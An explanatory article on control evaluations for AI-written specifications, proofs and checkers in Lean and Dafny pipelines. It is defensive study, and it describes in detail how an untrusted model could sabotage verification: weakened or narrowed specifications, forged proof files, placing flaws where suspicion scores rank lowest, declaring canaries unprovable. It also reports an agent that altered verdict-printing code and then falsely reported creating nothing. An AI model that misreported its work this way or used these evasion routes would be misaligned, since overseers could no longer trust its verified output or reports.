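# Control evaluations and red-team games for formal verification pipelines

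## What is tested when an untrusted model writes specifications, proofs and checkers

In formal verification, engineers prove that a program meets a precise description of its behaviour, and a separate program checks each step of the proof. Unlike testing, which tries a program on some inputs, a proof covers every input the description allows. The method was long rare because proofs took so much labour to write. The *New York Times* reporter Cade Metz writes that experts need years to verify software by hand. AI models have begun to take over that work. Metz names the start-ups Axiom and Logical Intelligence and the laboratories Anthropic and OpenAI among those hoping to verify the world's software in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof system.

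An *untrusted model* is an AI model that evaluators treat as possibly trying to cause harm unnoticed, whether or not they believe it is. A *control evaluation* tests whether the safeguards around such a model hold if it attacks them. In formal verification, this means measuring how often a flaw deliberately planted in the material behind the verdict "proved" gets past the checks and reviewers. That rate depends heavily on which piece of the material the model writes, because the automatic check covers much less of it than the word "proved" suggests.

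### From requirement to verdict

A verification pipeline starts from a requirement in ordinary language, such as "sort this list". Somebody turns it into a *formal specification*, a statement in a formal language of what the program or system must do. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) divides such a statement into a precondition, which the input must satisfy, and a postcondition, which relates the output to the input. Somebody then writes the program, or a mathematical model if the thing to verify is a physical system or code in another language, and a proof that it meets the specification. Finally, a small program called a *proof checker*, or kernel, accepts or rejects the proof, and that decision is the pipeline's verdict.

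A person or a model can write the specification, the proof or the checker. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models thousands of formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof for each. They also used models to translate specifications from one formal language into another. A second model compared each translation with its source, looking for tricks such as replacing a demanding postcondition with "true". The researchers then inspected a random sample by hand and still found a handful of specifications that a trivial program could satisfy. Some came from the models' translations, and others from people who had left something out.

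The kernel certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement, regardless of who wrote them. It has no access to the requirement the statement is meant to express. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequence with a sorting program. Write f(x) for the program's output on the list x. The specification requires that, for every list x and any two positions i < j in f(x), the item at i is no larger than the item at j. Suppose f ignores its input and always returns the empty list. An empty list has no positions, so no pair can be out of order, and the proof takes one line. The kernel correctly accepts the proof because the statement is true. The specification lacks a clause requiring f(x) to be a permutation of x, that is, to contain the same items the same number of times. With that clause, f would fail on the input [3, 1].

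The sorting statement without its permutation clause is an *unfaithful specification*, a formal statement that does not mean the same thing as the informal requirement. A *vacuous statement* is worse, because its assumptions can never all hold and it is therefore trivially true. If the sorting specification applied only to lists of negative length, every program would satisfy it. To recognise either fault, evaluators compare the statement with a *reference specification*, which trusted people have written or vetted and which serves as ground truth.

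Amster and colleagues have a test set of 182 pairs in which a requirement disagrees with its specification in Dafny, a verification language. All 182 pass verification. The builders of the underlying benchmark deliberately kept only defective cases that verify, so this result is not a measured failure rate. It does show that such cases are easy to find and that the verification result does not reveal them.

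### A pipeline from Rust to Lean

The company Runtime Verification described a working pipeline of this kind in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) and applied it to eight pieces of cryptographic Rust code as part of an Ethereum Foundation project. The code comes from Plonky3 and RISC Zero, systems that let one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly. A bug in one routine can silently invalidate every such proof.

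The work has four stages. First, tools translate the Rust into Lean. Engineers then state what the translated function should compute. Next, they search for proofs by hand, with Lean's built-in automation, and with two AI provers, Aristotle from Harmonic and Aleph from Logical Intelligence. Finally, Lean's kernel re-checks every proof, regardless of how it was found.

| Part | Who or what produces it | What the kernel's acceptance certifies |
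|---|---|---|
| Informal requirement | The designers of the cryptographic protocol | Nothing |
| Lean version of the program | Translation tools (Charon with Aeneas, or Hax), sometimes after an engineer has rewritten the Rust | Nothing about its match with the Rust |
| Formal specification | Engineers by hand, or the public libraries ArkLib and CompPoly | Nothing about its match with the requirement |
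| Proof | Engineers, Lean's automation, Aristotle, Aleph | That it establishes the stated theorem about the Lean version |
| Checker | Lean's developers | Nothing; the verdict presupposes that it works |

Because of the last stage, Klaus and colleagues write that "AI output cannot compromise soundness". This is true of the proofs, as long as the kernel is correct and receives the real proof. In that case, a bad proof from Aleph wastes some time but does no other harm. AI also had a limited part in this project. Aleph proved two theorems, while engineers designed the specifications and worked out the loop invariants and the harder algebraic identities. The claim does not cover the other rows of the table, and the engineers acknowledge that a proof holds only against the property somebody has specified.

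The translation is one step that the verdict does not cover. An independent analysis found that Hax's output differs from Rust's behaviour for certain code patterns, so the engineers kept to a fragment of Rust for which they consider the tool reliable. Where Aeneas cannot handle the production code, they rewrite its mathematical core as a simpler "model". For instance, they rewrote Plonky3's `fold_matrix` as `fold_step`, which works on a single integer type. They describe the two as semantically equivalent, which may well be true, but the kernel receives only `fold_step` and so cannot check this.

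One of the two theorems that Aleph proved, in February 2026, has a smaller gap. It concerns a function that decides how far each round of a cryptographic test shrinks the problem. In English, the property is that the function's result never exceeds the distance to a final height. The function also takes an optional argument, the height of the next input, but the printed Lean theorem fixes it to "none", so the proof covers only calls without a next input. The function seems correct, since the code takes the smaller of two distances and the bound should therefore hold with a next input too. But the English property is broader than the theorem, and no kernel could have detected the difference. An untrusted model could use this kind of narrowing to hide a fault.

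The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for the verdict "proved" to mean anything. Descriptions of Lean often define it narrowly. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), the notes of a lecture at MIT, names the kernel, about 8,000 lines of C++, as the only component that users must trust, and treats separately the risk that a statement differs from what its author meant. A broader definition is more useful for a control evaluation. In the Rust-to-Lean pipeline, it also includes the translation tools, the rewritten models, the specifications and the libraries they depend on.

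### Where an attacker can work

Leaving a gap in the proof is the obvious attack, but it is easy to detect. An author in Lean marks a missing step with the word `sorry`, which the system turns into an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof. Four of the six theorems about the Plonky3 function still contain `sorry` in the public repository. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor shows no double check mark beside an unfinished theorem. The mark does appear if the gap is in another theorem that the proof relies on, but one command lists by name every axiom the proof depends on, including the one `sorry` introduces. The kernel rejects a false step. These checks take little effort and no judgement, so an attacker does better to target the specification, the proof artefact and its environment, or the checker.

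A model can sabotage a specification without touching its main statement, by changing a definition or an assumption instead. Freer and Subramanian give an innocent example from Lean's main mathematics library, which sets the derivative of a function to 0 wherever no derivative exists. The library can then state the rule for differentiating a power of x without conditions, and the theorem is formally valid but misleading at the points where the ordinary rule fails. Mathematicians know about this convention, but they would not know about a definition that a model had hidden in its own file.

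The Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library, shows how an assumption can weaken a theorem. An AI agent converted the library at the Lean Focused Research Organization. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, gives the main theorem, which is that decompressing compressed data returns the original if the data are smaller than 1,024³ bytes (one gibibyte). The requirement has no such limit. The agent chose it to complete the proof, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it. An attacker could use a similar limit to exclude some inputs from the theorem, leaving the program free to do anything on them.

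De Moura presents formal specifications as the defence against poisoned models. He argues that an adversary can study a test suite and plant bugs that evade it, but a specification defines correctness independently of the AI that wrote the code. His example is a cryptographic library whose running time varies with the bits of the secret key. Tests and reviewers miss the leak, but trying to prove constant running time exposes it. This works if somebody thought to require constant running time and specified it correctly. In the same essay, however, a designer states a property and the AI turns it into a formal statement, so the specification is no longer independent of the AI unless a trusted person checks the formal statement against the designer's property.

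The proof artefact is more than a text. Lean proofs can contain programs, and anyone who builds a stranger's proof runs them. Such code can take over the user's machine, insert theorems that never went through the kernel, or change how Lean interprets the statement on the screen. The Lean Language Reference describes two stronger checks:

- A tool called lean4checker replays the stored proofs through the kernel. It trusts the format of the stored files, which an attacker can forge.
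- A tool called comparator starts from a theorem statement that the user writes in a trusted file. It builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, exports it, replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and confirms that the proved statement matches the trusted one. The tool's own documentation, *Comparator*, adds the option of a second kernel, nanoda.

These are additions to Lean, which, as *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* notes, was not originally designed to keep out malicious agents. Comparator also depends heavily on the trusted file. If the untrusted model supplies the theorem statement as well as the proof, comparator can correctly confirm a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

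A proof checker has a *soundness bug* if it can accept a proof of something false. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes one in Lean's kernel that led to a bogus "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026. A proof's author can also enlarge the checker openly, because Lean permits proofs by native evaluation, in which the kernel trusts the result of compiled code. Freer and Subramanian say this can be 10,000 times faster but adds the compiler to the trusted computing base. Neither lean4checker nor comparator can check such proofs. If an untrusted model writes the checker itself, say for a new formal language, the pipeline has no trusted part left. This is presumably why de Moura wants several independently written kernels and a verification layer separate from the AI that generates the code.

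### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending formal verification from programs to the world at large, to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, relative to the world model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues expect AI to write much of this because people cannot. Engineers can model an aircraft controller by hand, but probably not the world economy, so language models might write the world model as a set of probabilistic programs. AI could also suggest and criticise specifications, and write proofs that now need scarce specialists. People would audit the results and write the checker, which may need only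 a few hundred lines of code, so nobody would have to understand the system or its proof. This is a reasonable way to handle untrusted proofs, but people must still audit the world model and the specification, at a scale where auditing is hardest. The paper also proposes a prover that learns only mathematics and computer science, so that it knows too little about the outside world to seek power in it. That safeguard can't be used for an AI that writes the world model, because it has to know about the world.

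### Honest errors, deliberate errors and the control evaluation

An honest error and a deliberate one can look identical. For example, a tired engineer and a hostile model could each leave the permutation clause out of a sorting specification. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest authors, who want a valid proof but make mistakes, from malicious ones, who try to mislead the user or exploit the system, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Freer and Subramanian take a milder view, that a language model may find unsound workarounds that compile even when it isn't trying to deceive, but they recommend the same checks.

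Evaluators can learn little about sabotage from a low rate of honest error. Honest mistakes occur mostly where the work is difficult, and their past frequency is some guide to how often they will occur in future. An attacker chooses where to introduce an error, and will choose the place that the checks cover worst.

Bursuc and colleagues distinguish AI control from their own field because its techniques, such as oversight by weaker models, give no formal guarantees. This distinction matters less once a model writes the specification, because the kernel guarantees only the proof, and evidence about everything else has to come from trials. A control evaluation runs these trials as a game. The *red team*, which may be people or a model acting for them, plays the attacker. Its *attack policy* is its rule for deciding when and where to plant a flaw. A *planted flaw* is a fault that the red team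 inserts on purpose. The evaluators know its location, so they can score the results. The *auditors*, who may be people or trusted models, search for flaws without knowing where they are. Their *audit budget* is the amount of trusted review available, counted in items, hours or money.

In a hypothetical example, the auditors receive 100 specifications. The red team has tampered with 20 of them, but in 4 of those the flaw does not work as intended. The checks and auditors flag 12 of the 20 tampered specifications, including 2 of the 4 with ineffective flaws, and 8 of the 80 sound ones.

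- The *detection rate* is the share of planted flaws that checks and auditors catch: 12 out of 20, or 60%.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items that they flag as flawed: 8 out of 80, or 10%.
- The *sabotage success rate* is the share of attack attempts whose flaw works as intended and passes every check. Sixteen flaws worked and the defenders caught 10 of those, which leaves 6 out of 20, or 30%.

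Detection and success add up to 90% here rather than 100%, because 2 of the duds also slipped through.

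## Attack policies, planted flaws and audit budgets in a red-team game

A detection rate of 60% means little until the evaluators also state what the red team could change, what it knew about the checks and how much the auditors could read. They should settle these points before anyone plants a flaw. The game then runs in this order:

1. The evaluators choose tasks and write a reference specification for each, which they keep hidden.
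2. The untrusted model does some of the tasks honestly and attacks others.
3. Automatic checks reject whatever they can.
4. A trusted model or a simple program gives each remaining item a suspicion score.
5. Trusted reviewers read the most suspicious items until the audit budget runs out.
6. The evaluators open the reference specifications and compute the detection, false-alarm and sabotage success rates.

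### Tasks and ground truth

Writing the reference specifications is probably most of the work. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides 500 of them, made from reported issues in real Python projects with known correct fixes. For each task, a correct program must verify, while the original buggy program and most small alterations of the correct one must fail. Language models then attack the specification by looking for an input on which it forbids what the correct code does, and for a wrong program that verifies anyway. Re-running the verifier settles whether a disputed program passes, so nobody has to trust the auditors on that point. SWE-Proof is a coding benchmark with no attacker, but its materials would suit a control evaluation.

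One of its tasks concerns Matplotlib, a plotting library that was cutting off parts of some histograms. The reference specification requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point and each of the box's four sides to touch at least one. Suppose an untrusted model writes the specification and leaves out the touching requirement. For a plot with the single point (0, 0), a box running from −100 to 100 on both axes would satisfy the model's specification but violate the reference.

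That input and output form a counterexample, which proves that the flaw works. In general, let R(x, y) mean that the reference specification accepts output y on input x, and let S(x, y) mean the same for the model's specification. A flaw that weakens the specification works if some pair (x, y) makes S true and R false. A flaw that narrows the specification works if the requirement covers some input that the model's precondition excludes. The red team should give the evaluators its counterexample before the audit starts, and the auditors should not see it.

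The evidence that a proof or checker has been sabotaged is a false statement that the pipeline accepts as proved. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, tested a checker for proofs that a logical formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. The red team submitted bogus proofs for formulas that were satisfiable. An independent solver had found a satisfying assignment for each formula, which anyone can confirm by substituting the values.

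The defenders may not use the reference specification. In real use nobody has one, or there would be little reason to ask a model for it. Checking against the right answer would therefore make the auditors look far better than they are. The reference can also be wrong. In *A better Lean checker*, a proposal for checking proofs from untrusted agents, Rute (2025) wants whoever writes the reference to do so independently of the solution, test it extensively and ideally inspect it by hand. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* similarly writes top-level theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so any errors in them should be random rather than adversarial.

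### The formal counterpart of a backdoor

A backdoor in ordinary code is a hidden condition under which the program misbehaves. Earlier experiments with backdoored code measured how well tools and reviewers find the malicious lines, and the detection tool in *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) narrowed each suspect release to a dozen lines or fewer for people to read. Looking for malicious lines doesn't transfer well to specifications, where the flaw may be a missing clause. The table lists the equivalent of a backdoor for each place where an attacker can work.

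| What the attack policy may change | What a working flaw does | What settles that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Formal specification, including its definitions and assumptions | Lets a program verify although it breaks the requirement | An input and output that satisfy the model's specification and violate the reference |
| Translation of the program into the verifier's language | Makes the translated program differ from the real one | An input on which the two give different results |
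| Proof and the files around it | Makes the pipeline report a proof that does not exist, or a proof of another statement | A false statement with the verdict "proved" |
| Proof checker | Accepts an invalid proof | A false statement with an accepted proof |
| Tests, file protections and the code that prints the verdict | Turns a failed check into an apparent pass | A rerun outside the pipeline with the opposite result |

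An attacker can also exploit behavior that an honestly written specification leaves open. The specification for Philipp's checker requires only that it never accept a false claim of unsatisfiability. A checker that rejects valid proofs when it meets a secret trigger would satisfy this, and so would one that copies its input to an extra output channel. Philipp built neither, but argues from the theorem and the checks that both would pass, and that only a review of the specification could close the gap.

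Automatic checks use none of the audit budget, so the defenders should run all the standard ones. Otherwise the red team will win with attacks that people already know how to stop. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tests whether models can prove mathematical conjectures in Lean, has a sensible setup for checking untrusted proofs. The model works in one container, and comparator, the tool that matches a proof against a trusted statement, runs in another. Neither container has network access. Only the model's Lean source leaves its container, so altering its own copy of the statement or of Lean doesn't help the model. The evaluators still have to trust the kernel, comparator and the sandbox. This setup covers most of the proof row in the table, provided that the model did not write the statement.

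### Honest runs and attack runs

An attack policy should state what the red team knows, which files it may change, how many flaws it may plant, and whether it may leave a task alone. A model that can submit work to the checks repeatedly and keep the version that passes is a stronger attacker than one with a single attempt. Evaluators also need to count failed attempts, since the sabotage success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

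Evaluators can treat the model as an attacker without accusing it of being one. Arms-control officials have long complained that analysts of treaty verification assume a state will cheat after ratifying the treaty. The mathematician Rudolf Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that inspections keep states honest without working out what a state would gain by cheating.

Evaluators compute the false-alarm rate from the sound items in honest runs. Those runs also contain flawed items, because honest models make mistakes. When Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write its own specifications for the SWE-Proof tasks, only 56% passed their audit. They also report a 51% failure rate even among the issues that the model resolved, which suggests that the overall pass rate may be lower than 56%, unless the two figures cover different sets. The faulty specifications usually constrained only part of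 the required behaviour, and a saboteur would write the same kind.

Honest mistakes in the specifications complicate the scoring. An auditor who flags one has not raised a false alarm, because the item is flawed. But honest mistakes will also take up time that reviewers could spend on sabotage, and if half the specifications are faulty, a list of the 20 most suspicious may contain only honest mistakes. It would be better to repair these mistakes before measuring sabotage.

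The evaluators must also decide what counts as catching a flaw. If flagging an item is enough, an auditor can catch every flaw by flagging every item. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) gave its 25 human auditors five guesses at the specific cause of the sabotage. Formal verification allows a stricter rule, under which the auditor must produce a counterexample that a machine confirms. This rule would eliminate almost all false alarms about specifications, but auditors would get no credit for a well-founded suspicion that they could not turn into a counterexample.

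### Canary statements

Evaluators can test the proof stage without planting a flaw by giving the prover *canary statements*, which they know to be false. If the pipeline accepts a proof of one, something in it is broken. GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat server, proposed including canaries in provers' training problems. A prover rewarded for each accepted proof has an incentive to break the checker, and without canaries nobody would notice.

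Another version of the proposal uses a statement and its negation. Accepting both is a contradiction, so the evaluators do not need to know which is false and can use unsolved problems.

An accepted canary may mean that the kernel has a soundness bug, that the problem file contains an axiom implying the canary, or that the canary is true after all. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) recommends forbidding axioms in problem files and imported files to prevent the second case. To confirm that each canary is false, evaluators should keep a counterexample that a person can check without Lean. *ProofGate*, a package for auditing Lean provers, includes an automatic probe for negations and counterexamples that might help find these counterexamples.

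Rute raised the main objection in a reply to GasStationManager. He noted that competitions between conventional theorem provers already begin with a soundness test of this kind, but that a language model may not try to prove something blatantly false and may attempt only less obvious falsehoods. Some provers can also decline to prove a theorem. For example, the prompt in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) requires the model to end its answer by declaring the theorem "PROVABLE" or "UNPROVABLE". A saboteur could declare every canary unprovable and save its exploit for a theorem that matters.

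Canaries therefore have to look like ordinary work. INSAIT's *BrokenMath* contains 504 false theorems, derived from competition problems and verified by experts, and language models produce convincing but wrong proofs for such statements. This suggests that models will try to prove a false statement if the flaw is subtle enough. The evidence is limited, though, because *BrokenMath* studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user asserts, rather than attempts to deceive a proof checker. For a verification project, evaluators could take a theorem that the project needs and make it false in one edge case, for example by claiming for all lists a bound that fails only for the empty list.

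If developers discard each model that a canary catches during training, they may select for models that avoid canaries and exploit the checker elsewhere. GasStationManager raised this worry without knowing whether it is realistic.

Canaries test proofs and checkers but not specifications. Evaluators can test a specification with a program they know to be wrong, such as one of the original buggy programs in SWE-Proof. If that program verifies, the specification is too weak.

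### Twenty reviews for 1,000 modules

Suppose a model delivers 1,000 verified modules and the trusted reviewers have time to read 20. The suspicion score places 60% of planted flaws among the top 20, and the reviewers recognise 80% of the flaws they read, so the detection rate is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. If the reviewers choose their 20 modules at random instead, a flawed module has a 2% chance of being read, and the detection rate is 0.02 × 0.8, or 1.6%.

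Almost all of the protection comes from the ranking, which raises detection from 1.6% under random selection to 48%. Perfect reviewers would raise detection from 48% to 60% with the ranking, and from 1.6% to 2% with random selection.

The number of flaws also matters, and its effect depends on what the defenders do after they detect one. Suppose the red team plants three flaws and the auditors catch each independently with probability 48%.

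- If the defenders repair the flaws they find and accept the rest, at least one flaw survives with probability 1 − 0.48³, or 89%.
- If any detection leads them to reject the whole delivery, the attacker wins only when all three escape, with probability 0.52³, or 14%.

A sensible attacker would therefore plant many flaws under the first rule and only one under the second, where a single flaw succeeds 52% of the time. Evaluators should tell the red team which rule applies and let it choose how many flaws to plant.

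Assuming independence favours the defender, because the three flaws come from the same model and may share a style that the suspicion score either picks up or misses. In the extreme case, all three are in the top 20 with probability 60%, and otherwise none is. The attacker then wins under the rejection rule if none is in the top 20 (40%) or if the reviewers read all three and recognise none (0.6 × 0.2³, about 0.5%). This raises the attacker's chance of winning from 14% to about 40%.

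False alarms also do more harm when a single flag rejects a whole delivery. If reviewers wrongly flag 10% of the sound modules they read, they will reject 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, of honest deliveries. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% would lead them to reject 18%. The rule is therefore workable only if reviewers have to support each flag with evidence, and the confirmed counterexample is very useful for this.

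The 60% is the least reliable number in the example, because it describes flaws planted by a particular red team. An attacker who can compute the suspicion score will put the flaw in a low-ranked module, and the detection rate will fall to zero, which is worse than random selection. One defence is to spend part of the budget on randomly chosen modules. If ten reviews go to the ten top-ranked modules and ten to a random sample of the other 990, the detection rate for a flaw outside the top ten is 0.8%, which is low but does not depend on keeping the score secret.

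A suspicion score might use the number of altered programs that still verify, preconditions that are not in the requirement, or a trusted model's reading of the proof. In May 2025, GasStationManager tried using models as readers, asking o3 and Claude Opus 4 to judge Lean proofs without access to Lean. Both models found the gap in an invalid proof that a buggy version of Lean had accepted, but they also rejected a valid proof whose steps they could not follow. The test covered only two proofs and two models that are now old, so it gives no usable error rates, but the rejection of the valid proof illustrates why a score needs testing on honest work.

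### When an attack pays

A defender who can do only a few reviews might still deter an attacker who has something to lose. The standard mathematical treatment of this is the inspection game, which grew out of arms-control studies in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents these games as an extension of statistical testing to cases where the person under inspection may have manipulated the data.

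Let D be the probability that the defenders detect an attack, G the attacker's gain from an attack that succeeds, and L its loss if caught. Honest work is worth 0. The expected value of attacking is

(1 − D)G − DL.

This is positive only if G is greater than D(G + L), so attacking pays only while

D < G/(G + L).

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same threshold for a state deciding whether to break a disarmament treaty. In the example with 1,000 modules and one flaw, a detection rate of 48% deters the attacker if the loss from being caught is at least 1.08 times the gain from success. At a detection rate of 1.6%, the loss must be at least 61.5 times the gain.

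False alarms weaken deterrence, because an honest party may suffer too. If honest work triggers a false alarm with probability α, and the honest party then loses F, attacking is worthwhile while D is below (G + αF)/(G + L). If G equals L and F is half of L, the defenders need to catch 50% of attacks when there are no false alarms, 54.5% when they wrongly reject 18% of honest deliveries, and 72% when they wrongly reject 88%.

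Announcing the inspection policy can help the inspector. In Avenhaus's model with false alarms, an inspector can induce consistently legal behaviour by credibly committing to inspect at the right level, but not by merely choosing whether to inspect. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends this to a series of inspections at random times. The inspectee behaves legally as long as inspections remain, which is a good reason to keep a model from detecting that the audit budget is spent.

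The inspections must be unpredictable. In 1997 the city treasurer of Munich complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suspects that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time to avoid being caught. A model that can tell which deliveries the reviewers will read has the same advantage.

Some modules are more worth attacking than others. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models this with a defender who can audit one of n targets and chooses the probability of auditing each. The defender also chooses the size of the punishment, and punishment reduces the defender's own utility. The attacker learns these choices and picks the best target, or a dummy target worth nothing that represents not attacking. Blocki and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the policy because a security measure should work even when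 everybody knows about it.

The defenders could instead use the 20 reviews on modules where a flaw would be valuable to the attacker. Suppose there are only 30 of these among the 1,000, say those that handle secret keys. Reviewing 20 of the 30 at random gives a detection rate of 20/30 × 0.8, or 53%. That is slightly better than the 48% from the suspicion score, and the attacker cannot lower it by writing more innocent-looking flaws unless reviewers also become worse at recognising them. The defenders must know which modules matter, but this is often easier to determine than which ones look suspicious.

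In practice, unlike in the model, the 20 reviews are not interchangeable, because an expert on cryptography may be unable to judge a proof checker. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) covers auditors who can each inspect only certain targets. Real reviewers also miss flaws, and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) lists noisy or partial verification as an open problem for its own results.

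The larger difficulty is L. A fare dodger pays a fine and a state faces sanctions, but it is unclear what an AI model loses when reviewers catch it. The developers might retrain it or withdraw it. If the model does not care about this, or expects them to replace it soon anyway, L is 0, the threshold is 1, and attacking is worthwhile at any detection rate below 100%. The threshold is also close to 1 if the model places a very high value on a single success. Nobody can estimate G and L for a model the way an economist might estimate them from passengers' behaviour. And a model that plants flaws out of a habit acquired in training is not weighing gains against losses, so no detection rate will deter it. Detection still stops some of its flaws, but the defenders should not count on deterrence.

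The formula is more useful for designing the red team. Evaluators can award G points for a working flaw that the auditors miss, deduct L points for one they catch, and give nothing for honest work. If L is 0, the red team should attack at every opportunity, but if L is high, it should wait for the few tasks on which it expects to escape detection. A detection rate measured against the first kind of attacker may greatly overestimate how often auditors would catch the second, so evaluators should report the two rates separately.

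### The nearest published experiment

As of November 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that runs this whole game on a formal verification pipeline, though the literature is so new that one could have been missed. The closest is Philipp's red-team test of a system in which AI agents write all the code, specifications and proofs, and a human reviews only the specifications. For each class of attack, Philipp ran a fixed catalogue of planted flaws through the system's real checks, then repaired the gaps and reran the flaws that had exposed them.

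| Class of planted flaw | Planted | Accepted before repairs | Accepted after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogus proof submitted to a verified checker | 5 | 0 | Not applicable |
| Fault in the last translation step before the solver | 39 | 0 | Not applicable |
| Change to a protected specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden instruction to skip part of a verification | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that cannot fail | 7 | 7 | 0 |
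| False verdict from the code that prints results | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The formally verified checker and the translation validator stopped all 44 flaws aimed at them. The ordinary software that protects files, scans for shortcuts and reports results let through 14 of 17. These results don't estimate how often a real attack would succeed, because the flaws were not sampled from a larger population and the AI agent that coordinated the project also wrote the catalogue of them. Still, the large difference suggests that a red team would do better to attack the ordinary software than the proofs.

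The zeros after repairs are weaker evidence than they look, because Philipp wrote the repairs knowing about these flaws. A reviewer from outside the system tried two more variants against the first repair to the result-printing code. Both got through, and the code needed a second repair. An evaluation should withhold some attacks until the defenders have finished.

Philipp's test has no suspicion score and no limit on review, and it reports no false-alarm rate for the whole pipeline, so it provides no real figures to replace the 60% and 80% in the example above.

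It also lacks an attacker that adapts. Philipp first instructed AI agents to deceive the system on their own initiative, but they refused or stopped because of their safety guardrails, so the test used a fixed catalogue instead. Other evaluators may meet the same obstacle and need human attackers or a model without those guardrails. Before stopping, one agent did carry out an attack by altering the code that prints the verdict, then stated in its final report that it had created nothing. Evaluators should therefore score the files themselves rather than the model's account of its actions.

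## Experiments that test specifications against known flaws

A faulty specification can pass verification, so measuring how often auditors catch one requires a collection of specifications already known to be faulty. Since 2023 researchers have built several such collections, mostly to improve tools or rank models. How much readers can infer about sabotage from the results depends on who chose the flaws, whether they adapted the flaws to the detector, and whether the researchers also counted false alarms.

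### Mutation testing

Mutation testing looks for weak specifications by planting faults in the program. It has four steps:

1. Start from a program that verifies against its specification.
2. Make one small change to the program. The result is a *mutant*.
3. Run the verifier on the mutant, leaving the specification unchanged.
4. If the verifier rejects the mutant, try another. If it accepts, have a person work out whether the specification is too weak.

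*Clover* (Sun, Sheng et al., 2023) includes a Dafny program that returns the largest item in a nonempty array `a`. It sets `m` to the first item, then goes through the array and sets `m` to `a[i]` whenever `a[i] > m`. The specification requires the result to be at least as large as every item and to be one of the items. Suppose an untrusted model leaves out the second requirement, and a mutant of the program sets `m` to `a[i] + 1` instead of `a[i]`. On the array [3, 5], the mutant starts with 3, finds that 5 is larger, and returns 6. The weakened specification allows this because 6 is at least as large as both items, so the verifier accepts the mutant. This input and output give the evaluators a counterexample. The verifier would have rejected the mutant under the full specification.

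Some mutants survive every correct specification. Changing `>` to `≥`, for example, makes the program sometimes replace `m` with an equal number, but it still returns the right answer. Such an *equivalent mutant* is a false alarm that someone has to take time to dismiss.

A rejected mutant can also mislead, because the verifier rejects any program it cannot prove correct, even if it meets the specification. To verify a loop, Dafny needs an invariant, a property that holds on every pass, and it checks the invariant as well as the specification. If the code contains the invariant that `m` is one of the items read so far, Dafny rejects the `a[i] + 1` mutant for breaking it, although the weakened specification does not require this property. An untrusted model that also writes the invariants could use them to make a weak specification look strong.

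In *MutDafny*, Amaral and Mendes (2025) automated the method with 40 kinds of change taken from existing mutation tools and from bug fixes in public Dafny projects. They ran it on 794 programs and examined a subset of the surviving mutants by hand. According to *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), this subset contained 284 survivors from 24 programs, five of which had weak postconditions. Reading about 57 survivors for each weak specification would quickly use up a small audit budget. *DafnyCert* (2026) describes how some researchers reduce the reading by discarding mutants that pass a test suite, since equivalent mutants always pass.

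The larger problem for a control evaluation is that the mutants come from a fixed set. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* gives the example of a program that should pick out the odd numbers from a list. A mutation-based method accepted a specification that did not require the numbers to stay in order, presumably because none of its mutants shuffled them. An honest author would leave such a gap only by accident, but an attacker can run the same tool in advance and keep a weakness that no mutant exposes.

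Defenders can make the mutants harder to predict. In *Containment Verification* (2026), a language model writes Dafny specifications, and a model also invents a plausible modelling error for each one. Verification must fail with that error in place. A second check removes most of the content from the proof and its main invariant. If this stripped-down version still verifies, the specification is too weak.

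### Clover and what followed

Clover tests whether a program's code, annotations (its precondition and postcondition) and documentation are consistent with each other. One of its six checks is ordinary verification of the code against the annotations. In the other five, GPT-4 writes one part from another, and Clover compares the result with the original version of that part. It compares annotations by checking whether Dafny can prove them equivalent, code by running five test inputs, and documentation by prompting GPT-4.

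Sun and colleagues wrote 60 textbook-level programs and made four incorrect versions of each. They chose errors that would pass Dafny, usually by weakening the annotations. Clover accepted none of the 240 incorrect versions. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs when it ran each check once (a 25% false-alarm rate) and 52 when a check could pass on any of ten runs (13%).

In 120 of the incorrect programs, the documentation was intact but the annotations were wrong, either alone or along with the code. This case is the closest to a control evaluation, where the requirement is trusted and the model writes everything else. GPT-4 wrote new annotations from the documentation, and Dafny compared them with the old ones. This check caught all 120 programs, but it also rejected seven correct ones, even with ten runs. Comparing documentation was much less reliable, because GPT-4 often overlooked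 missing information.

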